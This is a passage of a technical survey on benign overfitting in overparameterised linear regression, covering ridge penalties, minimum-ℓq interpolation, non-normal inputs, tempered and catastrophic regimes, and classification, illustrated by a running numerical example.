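In the second case, the number of dimensions pₙ is finite but may grow with n. The variances fall exponentially, like e^(−k/τ), but every direction also has a small extra variance εₙ, as it would if each feature contained a little independent measurement noise. Overfitting is then benign exactly when pₙ grows faster than n and the total extra variance εₙpₙ is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The upper limit on εₙpₙ keeps the implicit penalty from shrinking the signal too much. The lower limit keeps the number of strong directions small compared with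 n. A direction counts as strong roughly when e^(−k/τ) exceeds εₙpₙ/n, so there are about τ·log(n/(εₙpₙ)) of them, and this number would be proportional to n if εₙpₙ were as small as n·e^(−n).

The running example, with εₙpₙ = 100, is close to this second case. Bartlett and colleagues regard benign overfitting as more generic in high but finite dimensions, because it can occur there with a wide range of spectra, whereas a fixed infinite-dimensional covariance must have eigenvalues that decay at almost exactly a particular rate.

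### What happens to the signal?

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced the loose bound on lost signal with one that distinguishes between directions. They also allowed an explicit ridge penalty μ, which changes the estimate to

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹y.

Up to constants, and provided that the eigenvalues of the weak part of XXᵀ plus μI are all of similar size, their upper bounds are

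bias ≤ Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢθᵢ*² + ((μ + Tₖ)/n)² · Σᵢ≤ₖ θᵢ*²/λᵢ

variance ≤ σ²(k/n + n·Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ² / (μ + Tₖ)²).

The explicit penalty μ and the total weak variance Tₖ enter only through their sum, so weak features can replace a penalty. The first part of the bias is the signal in the weak directions, all of which counts as error. In the running example, the fit would keep only about 1% of any signal moved to the weak features. The second part is the shrinkage of the strong directions. With μ = 0, it is (100/1,000)²‖θ*‖² = 0.01‖θ*‖², close to the true value of 0.008‖θ*‖².

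Because of the division by λᵢ, shrinkage is greatest in the weakest of the strong directions. If one of the ten strong features had variance 0.1 instead of 1, the corresponding entry of SᵀS would be about 100, and the fit would lose about 100/200, or half, of that feature's coefficient.

Tsigler and Bartlett prove matching lower bounds for a suitable choice of k, though the bound on the bias holds only on average over random signs of the true coefficients. Their upper bounds also no longer require inputs to be independent along their principal directions, so they apply to many kernel methods. A positive penalty is still useful when the variances fall too quickly for the weak directions to regularise the fit, but it can be tiny. In one of their examples, where the variances decay exponentially, a penalty of n·e^(−n^(1/3)) is enough for the excess risk to vanish. This penalty is about 0.05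 at n = 1,000.

### When is the best penalty zero or negative?

If the weak features already regularise the strong ones too much, a negative penalty μ can remove some of the excess. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that, for a two-level spectrum with p/n much larger than n/k, a negative penalty can shrink the signal less without increasing the order of the variance. This matters most when there is little noise.

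The 100,000 weak features are too few to act as a pure penalty, so subtracting their contribution from the best total penalty doesn't reliably give the best explicit penalty μ. The best penalty on the ten strong features alone is known to be 10σ²/‖θ*‖², and the weak features already contribute 100. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives this kind of subtraction formula, which gives μ = 10 − 100 = −90 when ‖θ*‖² = σ². But a negative μ enlarges the weak coefficients, and the noise they add to predictions grows like 1/(100 + μ)². When μ is below about −81, the matrix XXᵀ + μI also has negative eigenvalues.

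Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, give a formula for the risk that includes both effects. Applied to the running example, it gives the following values, with excess risk in units of σ²:

| Signal variance ÷ noise variance | Best penalty μ | Excess risk at μ = 0 | Excess risk at best μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 140 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
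| 1 | about 11 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 10 | about −40 | 0.102 | 0.070 |

The best ridge penalty is zero when the signal variance is about 1.4 times the noise variance. Near that ratio, plain interpolation predicts almost as well as ridge regression with a tuned penalty. At ratios of 0.1 and 10, tuning the penalty cuts the excess risk by about a third.

Wu and Xu also show when the best penalty is negative and when it is positive. A larger penalty always reduces the variance, so the best penalty can be negative only because of its effect on the bias. It is negative when noise is low and the coefficients tend to be larger on the high-variance features, as in the running example. If the coefficients tend to be larger on the low-variance features, the best penalty is positive even without noise. If the coefficients are unrelated to the variances, it is positive whenever there is noise. The best penalty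 is never negative when the model has fewer parameters than examples.

The benefit of a negative penalty also depends on testing with fresh inputs. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive an equation for the best penalty when the test inputs are the training inputs and only the noise is new. Its solutions are always positive if there is any noise, because an exact fit loses no signal at the training inputs, so a negative penalty would have nothing to correct. However, Kobak and colleagues found that a negative penalty can be best on real data, according to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024).

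A statistician can also choose the weak features. In *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020), adding more and more pure-noise features and tuning their variance brought the exact fit close to optimally tuned ridge regression on the strong features alone.

### What if p/n stays constant?

In the benign cases above, p grows faster than n. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, studied the case where both grow and p/n tends to a constant γ. For features of equal variance 1 and γ > 1, the excess risk tends to

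‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The two terms are the limits of the equal-variance formulas given earlier, and at γ = 100 they give the last row of the first table. If the signal variance is at most σ², the exact fit is always worse than predicting zero. If the signal variance is 5σ², the best ratio above 1 is about 1.8, where the excess risk is 3.5σ², compared with 5σ² for predicting zero. Ridge regression with a well-tuned positive penalty predicts better than the exact fit at every ratio.

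For unequal variances, Hastie and colleagues give a formula that we can rearrange into three steps. First find the number κ for which

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

Then compute D = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)². The excess risk is approximately

[n/(n − D)] · Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ*² · κ²/(λᵢ + κ)² + σ² · D/(n − D).

The product nκ is the implicit ridge penalty. In the running example κ is 0.0999, so the penalty is 99.9, and D is 18.1. The formula gives 0.0084‖θ*‖² for lost signal and 0.0184σ² for noise. Unlike the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, the formula has no unknown constants, but its guarantee requires that p/n stay bounded and that the variances not approach zero.

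It also shows why overfitting cannot be strictly benign when the ratio γ = p/n is constant. The p terms λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) add up to n, so the sum of their squares is at least n²/p, with equality only if all the variances are equal. The noise term is therefore at least σ²/(γ − 1) for any spectrum, and tends to zero only if γ tends to infinity. Features with equal variances reach this minimum but lose the most signal.

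Hastie and colleagues also give a model in which the strong directions arise naturally. The response depends on a few hidden variables, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. With more features, the measurement noise averages out and the hidden variables become easier to recover, so the excess risk of the exact fit falls steadily as γ rises above 1. At large γ, the best ridge penalty tends to zero even though the responses are noisy.

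In practice, nobody knows θ* or σ², and the training error of an exact fit is always zero. The test error can still be estimated by leaving out one example at a time and predicting it from the others. Hastie and colleagues show that this needs only one fit. With G = (XXᵀ)⁻¹, the error in predicting the i-th response when it is left out is the i-th entry of Gy divided by the i-th diagonal entry of G.

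### What can a bound based on the norm explain?

These results come from analysing the formula for one fit, the minimum-norm fit. Classical learning theory uses capacity bounds that hold for every predictor in a class at once, an approach called uniform convergence. If such a bound worked here, it would show which property of the minimum-norm fit lets it predict well, and it would also apply to other fits with that property.

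This had looked unlikely for two reasons. Bounds that hold for all predictors of a given norm, whatever their training error, fail in some settings where the minimum-norm fit predicts well. Existing bounds that used the zero training error contained large constants and logarithmic factors. Even a factor of 2 is too much for an exact fit to noisy data, because the test error, noise included, must tend to the noise variance σ², and a bound of 2σ² is too weak to prove this.

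Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, restricted the class to exact fits of low norm and proved a bound whose leading constant tends to 1. For normal inputs, with high probability, every exact fit θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B satisfies

test error ≤ (1 + γₙ) · B² · T/n,

where T is the total variance of the weak directions and B is at least ‖θ*‖. The correction γₙ tends to zero if the number of strong directions is small compared with n and the effective rank r of the weak ones grows.

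The running example shows why the constant in the bound matters. The squared norm of the minimum-norm fit is about 10σ² + 0.91‖θ*‖², and nearly all of the first term comes from memorising noise. Multiplying by T/n = 0.1 gives a test error bound of about σ² + 0.09‖θ*‖². The first term now equals the error that no predictor can avoid, so only the second remains as a bound on the excess risk. An older bound with twice the constant would have added another σ². The actual test error is about 1.018σ² + 0.008‖θ*‖².

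The same bound applies to exact fits slightly longer than the minimum, and a fit 5% longer has a bound about 10% higher. Suppose σ² = 1 and gradient descent starts from a random vector of squared length 1 instead of from zero. The squared length of its limit rises by about 1, so the bound rises by 0.1. The actual error rises by only about 0.001, because a random start lies almost entirely in the weak features. The bound rises more because it also covers exact fits that put the extra length where it increases the error most.

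Koehler and colleagues combine the bound with an estimate of the minimum norm to recover the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues in a slightly weaker form. Only the total variance of the weak directions, rather than of all directions, has to be small compared with n, so the conditions can still hold when a few directions have very high variance.

The result is more useful for studying asymptotic limits than for particular data sets. The theorem requires γₙ to be at most 1, but the proof allows a constant in γₙ as large as 66. With that value, the correction for ten strong directions alone is 66 × √(10/1,000) = 6.6, so the theorem would not formally apply to the running example. It also requires normally distributed inputs, although Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold more widely. The proof extends from normal to subgaussian errors.

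## Does the effect extend to sparse signals and other norms?

In the running example, the features that carry the signal also have the highest variance. If all features have variance 1 instead, the minimum-norm interpolator loses on average a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal, however few features the signal involves. Interpolators that minimise other norms can recover a sparse signal, but they spread the noise less evenly across the features.

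### Why the Euclidean norm cannot use sparsity

A signal is sparse if only s of the p true coefficients are nonzero, with s much smaller than p. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the Euclidean length of a coefficient vector, or the distribution of independent normal inputs with equal variances. But a rotation can spread a signal in one feature over all p features. The minimum-norm fit therefore has the same expected error for the sparse signal and the spread-out one.

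Methods that don't interpolate can use sparsity. The lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared error, has an excess risk of order σ²s·log(p)/n, close to the best any method can guarantee. With 1,000 examples, a million features and one nonzero coefficient, this is about 0.014σ². Interpolation doesn't have to increase the excess risk much. According to Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Leads to Benign Overfitting for Sparse Linear Regression*, the lower bound for exact fits adds only one term, of order σ²n/p, or 0.001σ² here. It is hard to find an exact fit that comes close to this bound.

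### What basis pursuit does with noise

Basis pursuit chooses the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. That fit has at most n nonzero coefficients, and without noise it recovers a sufficiently sparse signal exactly. With noise, it has to reproduce n arbitrary errors using only about n of the p features.

For independent standard normal inputs and normal noise, the excess risk is approximately

σ²/log(p/n).

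Kur and Pathak (2026) derive this rate geometrically in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. The p columns of X and their negatives are 2p points in n-dimensional space. If the data are pure noise with σ = 1, the ℓ1 norm of the fit is the factor by which the convex hull of these points must be enlarged to reach the noise vector. The hull is close to a ball of radius √(2·log(p/n)) and the noise vector has length about √n, so the ℓ1 norm is about √(n/(2·log(p/n))). The noise vector lies on a face of the enlarged hull, and this face has n corners, one for each nonzero coefficient. The sizes of these coefficients vary roughly like exponential random variables, whose mean square is twice their squared mean. The squared Euclidean length of the fit is therefore about 2/n times its squared ℓ1 norm, or 1/log(p/n).

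At p/n = 1,000 the logarithm is 6.9, so the leading term of the excess risk is about 0.145σ². The next term in Kur and Pathak's expansion adds about 0.02σ². To halve the leading term, p/n would have to reach a million. Noise adds only 0.001σ² to the risk of the minimum Euclidean norm fit at p/n = 1,000.

Earlier upper bounds for basis pursuit were of order σ² and did not shrink, and Chinot and others conjectured that the error does not vanish under ordinary noise. *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (2021) refuted the conjecture with matching upper and lower bounds. Its theorem requires p to lie between a constant times n and exp(κn^(1/5)), for some constant κ, and the number of nonzero coefficients to be at most about n divided by a power of log(p/n). Kur and Pathak's conditions are similar. Basis pursuit therefore overfits benignly in the strict sense when p/n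 tends to infinity, although its error vanishes extremely slowly.

### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

The ℓq norm is (Σ|θⱼ|^q)^(1/q). For any q above 1, the coefficients of the minimum-ℓq exact fit have the form

θ̂ⱼ = sign(cⱼ)·|cⱼ|^(1/(q−1)), with c = Xᵀa

for some vector a of n weights. When q = 2, the coefficients are simply c, the combination of training inputs from the span argument. When q = 1.1, they are tenth powers, so a feature with twice the value of cⱼ gets 1,024 times the coefficient. A high power makes a true signal feature stand out from a million others. It also concentrates the fitted noise on whichever features happen to correlate with it.

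Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, identified this tension: a stronger bias towards sparsity recovers the signal better but increases the harm from noise. Their proof uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces a problem about a random normal matrix with one about random vectors. For minimum-norm interpolation, the simpler problem is to minimise ‖θ‖_q over all θ with

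hᵀ(θ − θ*) ≥ √n · √(σ² + ‖θ − θ*‖²),

where h holds p independent standard normal values. For n = 1,000, p = 1,000,000, noise variance 1 and a single true coefficient of 1, solving it numerically gives approximately:

| Exponent q | Error on the signal feature | Error on the other features | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| 1.1 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.062 |
| 1.2 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.175 |
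| 1.3 | 0.619 | 0.003 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

Basis pursuit loses little of the signal but is sensitive to noise, while minimising the Euclidean norm loses much of the signal but is less sensitive to noise. Minimising the ℓp norm with p = 1.1 gives less than half the error of either method, but still more than four times the lasso's error of 0.014.

For a fixed q between 1 and 2 and a constant noise level, Donhauser and colleagues proved that the excess risk is of the order of the larger of

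p^(2q−2)/n^q and n/p.

The first term comes from lost signal and the second from fitted noise. At p = n² they are n^(3q−4) and 1/n, so q = 1.1 gives a rate of n^(−0.7). As q approaches 1, the exponent of the signal term falls towards −1, but the constant in front of the noise term grows exponentially in 1/(q − 1). Shrinking q − 1 at the rate 1/log log p balances the two terms, and the error is then about 1/n up to logarithmic factors.

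The theorem assumes standard normal inputs, normal noise and a single nonzero coefficient. It also requires p to lie between n and n^(q′/2), up to logarithmic factors, where q′ = q/(q − 1), and it excludes values of q too close to 1. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar advantage for exponents between 1 and 2 in classification with noisy labels. Koehler and colleagues' bound also implies that these norms outperform ℓ1, but it never gives rates faster than n^(−1/4).

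Small changes in the norm can therefore change the error a lot. With a million features, the ℓ1 norm of a vector is at most 3.5 times its ℓ1.1 norm, yet the errors of the two fits in the table differ by a factor of 2.7. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, show that this factor can grow without limit. If p is at least n^(1+γ) for some γ > 0, and q is 1 plus a constant over log p, the ℓ1 and ℓq norms agree up to a constant factor for all p. But on pure noise, the error of the ℓq fit falls like a negative power of n, while that of the ℓ1 fit falls only like 1/log(p/n). A bound that depends on the norm only up to a constant factor cannot explain this difference.

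### Fitting signal and noise with different parameters

An exact fit doesn't have to use one norm for both jobs. Muthukumar and others proposed a two-step procedure that estimates the signal with a method such as the lasso, then fits the remaining residuals exactly with the minimum Euclidean norm. Zhou and Ge obtained much the same result from a single run of gradient descent. They wrote the coefficients as

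θ = v + λ(w∘w − u∘u),

which is a diagonal linear network with an extra linear term v. Training starts from v = 0 and from a tiny value α for every entry of w and u. Let r be the vector of predictions minus responses and g = Xᵀr/n. With step size η, each step is

v ← v − ηg

w ← w∘(1 − 2ηλg)

u ← u∘(1 + 2ηλg).

The updates to w and u are multiplicative. With a large λ, the entries for true signal features grow exponentially, because their gradients are large and keep the same sign, while the other entries stay close to zero. Once the network has fitted the signal, the gradients are small, and v, which grows only additively, fits the remaining noise. The updates to v behave like those of ordinary gradient descent from zero, so they spread that noise over all p features.

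Zhou and Ge proved that the training error tends to zero while the excess risk stays below a constant times

σ²s·log⁵(p)/n.

This matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. By contrast, the excess risk is of order ‖θ*‖² for the minimum-ℓ2 fit and σ²/log(p/n) for the minimum-ℓ1 fit. The result holds for independent standard normal inputs and normal noise of bounded variance, with n at least of order s⁴ and at most of order √p, again up to logarithmic factors. For larger n, up to about p^(2/3), the bound has an additional term for fitted noise.

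The improvement is asymptotic. At p = 1,000,000, log⁵(p) is about 500,000, so the bound is too large to be informative for a sample of 1,000. With one signal feature, p = n² and all constants set to 1, the bound falls below the ℓ1 rate only when n exceeds about 3.6 billion. Zhou and Ge attribute the extra logarithms to the difficulty of analysing the training dynamics. A more practical limitation is that the user must know the noise level σ to set the prescribed λ.

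### What changes when the inputs are not normal?

Until recently, nearly all results for norms other than the Euclidean one needed normal inputs, because their proofs used the min-max theorem. Kur and Bizeul replaced it with a geometric property of the norm called 2-uniform convexity. A norm has this property with constant t > 0 if, for all vectors f and g,

‖(f + g)/2‖² + t·‖(f − g)/2‖² ≤ (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2.

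The midpoint between two different vectors of norm 1 must therefore have a norm below 1 by a definite amount. An exact fit to noise plus unexplained signal then has a noticeably larger norm than a fit to noise alone, so minimising the norm favours solutions that explain the signal. For ℓq norms with q between 1 and 2, the constant t is proportional to q − 1, and the property fails at q = 1.

With this approach, Kur and Bizeul extended the rates of Donhauser and colleagues to inputs whose entries are independent, symmetric and subgaussian with equal variances, such as random values of ±1. The noise must still be normal, and the signal can depend on only a bounded number of features. Their bound on the error from lost signal is the same as for normal inputs, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound on the error from fitted noise grows faster as q approaches 1, so q has to stay slightly further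 from 1 to keep the rate near 1/n.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, found that at q = 1 itself the distribution of the inputs can determine whether overfitting is benign. They separated the fit into strong and weak features, as in the running example. For any choice of strong coefficients, the weak features must fit the residual vector z exactly. If the weak inputs are normal and numerous enough, the smallest norm of the weak coefficients that fit z is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of z, for ℓ1 as well as for other ℓq norms. Minimising the total norm is therefore approximately least squares on the strong features.

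Now suppose every input is ±1 times a constant. If p is greater than 2n·2ⁿ, the weak features very probably include every possible pattern of signs across the n examples. The smallest ℓ1 norm with which they can fit z is then proportional to the largest absolute entry of z. The strong coefficients are therefore those that make the largest residual as small as possible, and one large error can change them. Barzilai and Shamir constructed independent subgaussian noise of variance σ² for which, even with no signal, the minimum-ℓ1 fit has an excess risk of at least σ²·log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With normal inputs of the same variances and the same exponentially large p, overfitting can be benign.

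The counterexample needs about 2.5 × 10³² features for 100 examples, so it doesn't show that basis pursuit fails on ±1 inputs at realistic sizes. But no theorem guarantees that the error vanishes there either. Kur and Pathak's proof relies on the exact distribution of the faces of a normal random hull, and for other subgaussian inputs their method gives only a bound that does not shrink.

### Other norms when the variances differ

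For every exponent above 1, including infinity, Barzilai and Shamir proved that overfitting is benign under conditions close to those for the Euclidean norm. Interest in large exponents comes partly from optimisers such as Adam, which select the minimum-ℓ∞ fit in some settings. The theorem requires independent subgaussian inputs with mean zero, and independent subgaussian noise with constant variance that doesn't depend on the inputs. In its simplest form, there are k strong features with variances of constant order, which carry the whole signal, and m weak features of variance v. With k much smaller than n, overfitting is benign, up to logarithmic factors, if

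v·m^(2/q′)·k^(max(2/q − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q′, 1)).

The left-hand inequality keeps the fit from shrinking the signal too much, and the right-hand one lets the weak features absorb the noise. In the running example, n = 1,000 has to lie well between these limits:

| Exponent q | Lower limit for n | Upper limit for n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 2,154 |
| 2 | 100 | 100,000 |
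| 3 | 4,642 | 100,000 |
| ∞ | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

Only the Euclidean norm meets both conditions comfortably. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the table doesn't prove that the other fits do badly. The error bound is also loose. One of its terms is roughly the fourth root of (k + log n)/n, which is about 0.36 in the running example, before a further constant.

Barzilai and Shamir's most general theorem covers any norm for which the smallest coefficient vector that fits typical residuals with the weak features has a norm nearly proportional to the residuals' Euclidean length. The weak features may then have different variances and carry part of the signal, but the error includes that part.

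Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, reached similar conclusions for every finite q above 1 under weaker tail assumptions. They split the features into a set J that estimates the signal and a remainder that absorbs noise, an approach they call feature space decomposition. On J, the exact fit behaves like a penalised estimator, as it does with the Euclidean norm.

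For q between 1 and 2, the noise in one version of their theorem needs only a fourth moment that is bounded relative to its variance. The inputs must be independent of each other and of the noise, and after rescaling must have slightly more than 2q′ bounded moments. This is just over four moments at q = 2 but over 22 at q = 1.1, because fits with small q magnify extreme inputs. Another version allows features to be correlated within J and within the remainder, provided the two groups are independent of each other, the noise is subgaussian, and convex functions of the rescaled inputs stay close to their means. Normal inputs and independent bounded inputs satisfy the last condition.

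In the version with finite moments, the cost of fitted noise is of order σ²n/R, where

R = (Σ λⱼ^(q′/2))² / Σ λⱼ^(q′)

and the sums run over the variances of the features outside J. At q = 2 this is the effective rank Rₖ of Bartlett and colleagues. For m weak features of equal variance, R = m at every q, so the noise cost in the running example is of order 0.01σ², with a constant that depends on q. The theorem still requires n to be at most a constant times a smaller quantity, about m^(2/q′) for equal variances and q up to 2, which corresponds to the upper limit in the table.

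This requirement separates their theory from that of Donhauser and colleagues. If all p features have equal variance, p must exceed roughly n^(q′/2), the upper limit of the earlier theorem. Beyond that point, the ℓq norm acts like the Euclidean norm on the fitted noise and no longer benefits from sparsity. Recovering a signal of constant size then requires it to lie in high-variance features, as in the Euclidean case. In the million-feature example, the crossover is at q = 4/3, and the fit at q = 1.3, just below it, already loses most of the signal.

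The range of suitable spectra also depends on q. For variances that fall like k^(−α), the conditions of Adamczak and colleagues allow α up to 2(q − 1)/q, which is 1 for the Euclidean norm, 0.67 at q = 1.5 and 0.18 at q = 1.1. The limit itself requires extra conditions, and a flat spectrum does not work unless the signal vanishes. The guarantees can be weak even inside this range. At q = 1.5 and α = 0.2, with the best choice of p, their bound on the excess risk falls only like n^(−0.09), so a thousand times more data roughly halves it.

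## How common are the conditions for benign overfitting, and what happens when they fail?

Most of the theorems so far let the number of features grow with the number of examples, but in practice the task usually stays the same while the data set grows. If we keep the 100,010 features of the running example and collect more data, the fitted noise adds more to the excess risk, because the same weak features have to fit the noise in more examples. By the formula of Hastie and colleagues, it adds 0.018σ² at n = 1,000, 0.11σ² at n = 10,000 and σ² at n = 50,000.

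### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their expected test error behaves as n grows and the data distribution stays fixed. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In classification, catastrophic means no better than random guessing. One simple tempered method predicts the response of the nearest training example. The prediction includes that example's noise, so the excess risk tends to σ².

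For kernel regression, which is linear regression on the kernel's features, the outcome depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall:

| Outcome | Excess risk as n grows | Eigenvalues | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | tends to 0 | 1/(k·log^β k), β > 1 | no well-known one in fixed dimension |
| Tempered | tends to (α − 1)σ² | k^(−α), α > 1 | Laplace, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w) |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | k^(−log k) or faster | Gaussian, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²) |

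The tempered value follows from the formula of Hastie and colleagues, in which noise adds σ²D/(n − D) to the test error. For eigenvalues k^(−α), the sums that define n and D approach multiples of the integrals of 1/(1 + x^α) and 1/(1 + x^α)². The ratio of these integrals gives D/n = 1 − 1/α, so the noise adds (α − 1)σ². Bartlett and colleagues had already shown that such spectra are not benign, but not how much error the noise adds.

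Smooth kernels give small eigenvalues to rapidly varying functions, so their eigenvalues fall quickly. For inputs that fill d dimensions, the Laplace kernel's eigenvalues fall like k^(−(d+1)/d), which gives an excess risk of σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel is much smoother, and its eigenvalues fall like exp(−k^(2/d)), faster than any power of 1/k.

The shape of the fitted function explains why this prevents benign overfitting. In a fixed dimension, the gaps between training inputs shrink as n grows. A benign fit has to pass through each noisy response and return to the true function within a small fraction of the gap. The Laplace kernel in one dimension joins neighbouring points by nearly straight lines, so the noise affects every prediction between them. The Gaussian kernel's fit is too smooth to turn sharply and can swing far beyond the responses, as a high-degree polynomial does.

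Some other kernel methods produce the necessary spikes. Kernel smoothing predicts with a weighted average of the training responses. If a training example's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches it, the average can fit every response exactly and still overfit benignly. Adding a fixed positive ridge penalty to kernel regression also makes its excess risk vanish, but it no longer fits the responses exactly.

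The formula behind the table was derived with non-rigorous methods and treats the kernel's features as normal random variables. This assumption affects the constant. For the one-dimensional Laplace kernel, the formula predicts an excess risk of σ², but drawing straight lines between neighbouring points gives 2σ²/3, the mean square of a weighted average of two independent errors. Overfitting is tempered in either case. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues with normal features and exact power-law spectra, the test error was close to the predicted ασ².

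### What if the true relation is not linear?

Even a suitable spectrum does not guarantee benign overfitting when no linear model is correct. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, studied inputs with two parts, s and w. The first has a fixed dimension and an almost arbitrary distribution. The second is high-dimensional, and its values for different examples are nearly orthogonal. The strong and weak features of the running example have roughly this form.

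For any coefficients v on s, the coefficients on w must fit the residuals yᵢ − sᵢᵀv. Because the vectors wᵢ are nearly orthogonal, fitting each residual adds its square divided by ‖wᵢ‖² to the squared norm. The minimum-norm fit therefore chooses v to minimise approximately

‖v‖² + Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢᵀv)²/‖wᵢ‖².

In the running example every ‖wᵢ‖² is about 100, so this is the ridge regression with penalty 100 found earlier. In general, as n grows, the sum outweighs ‖v‖² and the fit becomes weighted least squares, in which examples with shorter weak vectors count more. If the mean response is linear in s, every weighting has the same best coefficients, so the weights do no harm. Otherwise the best line depends on the weights, and the fit generally converges to a different line from the best unweighted one.

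In Shamir's example, s is a single number spread evenly around zero, say between −1 and 1, and y = exp(s) with no noise. The weak features w are random, with a scale that varies so that ‖w‖² is close to y. The best linear predictor has a slope of about 1.10. In the weighted regression, the factor 1/‖w‖² cancels y, so the estimated slope tends to zero. The excess risk is about 0.41, the same as for always predicting zero, although the covariance matrix meets the usual conditions. The failure requires both a curved relation between s and y and weak-feature vectors of varying length. If all the lengths were equal, the weighting would have no effect and the slope would be correct.

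Shamir also argues more generally that benign overfitting under one loss can rule it out under another. Gradient descent reaches the same exact fit to the training data under many losses, but the best predictor can differ between them. Suppose the responses are 1 plus exponentially distributed noise with mean 1, and the only strong feature is a constant. The minimum-norm fit then converges to a prediction of 2, the mean response, which is optimal for squared error. The best prediction for absolute error is the median, about 1.69, so overfitting is not benign for that loss.

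The argument extends to a single neuron, which applies a nonlinear function to a linear prediction z. Suppose the neuron outputs z when z is positive and z/2 when it is negative, the true output is always 0, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Fitting the data exactly requires z = 1 for half the examples and z = −2 for the others. With a constant strong feature, z tends to the average, −0.5, so the neuron outputs −0.25 instead of 0. Shamir proved that only a linear function avoids such a shift for every noise distribution with mean zero.

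These theorems require more dimensions than earlier ones. In Shamir's basic example with normal weak features, their number must grow faster than n³.

### Why classification fares better

In classification with labels of ±1, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the shortest θ for which yᵢxᵢᵀθ is at least 1 on every example. The weak features now have to make up only the shortfall where the strong features give less than 1. Shamir showed that the strong coefficients approximately minimise

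‖v‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢᵀv)²/‖wᵢ‖².

The weights can still distort v, but classification depends only on the sign of the prediction, which is often correct even when v is distorted. If a linear classifier separates the clean classes with a margin and the strong inputs are bounded, overfitting is benign whenever the share of randomly flipped labels is below some positive threshold. For suitably symmetric classes, it is benign for any share below one half. Benign overfitting is not guaranteed for every distribution, and Shamir gives a counterexample.

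Most of this theory leaves out the intercept that practical classifiers include. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) proved that overfitting can still be benign with an intercept. The intercept acts as a constant feature shared by all examples. This makes their inputs less orthogonal, so the proof sometimes requires a larger total variance, though not when all variances are equal.

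### Combining two inputs

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, studied the use of two inputs together to predict the same response, where both inputs may be high-dimensional and correlated with each other. If each input separately satisfies the effective-rank conditions of Bartlett and colleagues (r₀/n, k*/n and n/R* all tend to zero), the combined input does too, whatever the correlation between them.

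If either input fails the conditions, the combination may or may not satisfy them. Suppose one input has a strong direction but too few weak ones to absorb the noise, and the other has many weak directions but no strong one. Each fails on its own, but together they can satisfy all three conditions.

A small addition can also destroy the property. Suppose the first input has one direction of variance 1 and n³ directions of variance n⁻⁴. The second input is a copy of the first plus independent variation, mostly in about cn directions of variance n⁻², where c is a large enough constant. The added variance totals only about c/n, which vanishes as n grows. But the variance in the first input's weak directions totals only 1/n, so the new directions account for much of the combined input's weak variance, and there are too few of them to spread the noise of n examples. For the combined input, n/R*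 tends to c/(c + 2)² instead of zero.

The conditions are sufficient for benign overfitting but not necessary. Liu and Xia constructed two regressions that are benign without meeting them, but whose combination has an excess risk that does not vanish. For classification, any combination of outcomes is possible, and joining two inputs can make classification benign while regression on the same data remains non-benign. Their results on prediction error assume normally distributed inputs.

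### Benign misfitting

In some problems, any linear predictor that generalises well must have a large training error. Ranade and Sahai (2026) call this benign misfitting in *The Fourth Quadrant*. Their model has one strong feature of variance γ, d weak features of variance 1, and no noise in the responses. To make the calculation exact, they give every training example a response of 1, a strong-feature value of √γ, and a weak-feature vector of squared length d that is orthogonal to the other examples' weak-feature vectors.

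The minimum-norm fit recovers a fraction γn/(d + γn) of the strong coefficient. Multiplying the whole fit by some c > 1 recovers more of it, but also multiplies every training prediction by c. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 50, the exact fit recovers 9% of the coefficient and has a test error of 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best multiple, c = 10, reduces the test error to 0.09, but it predicts 10 for every training response of 1, a squared error of 81.

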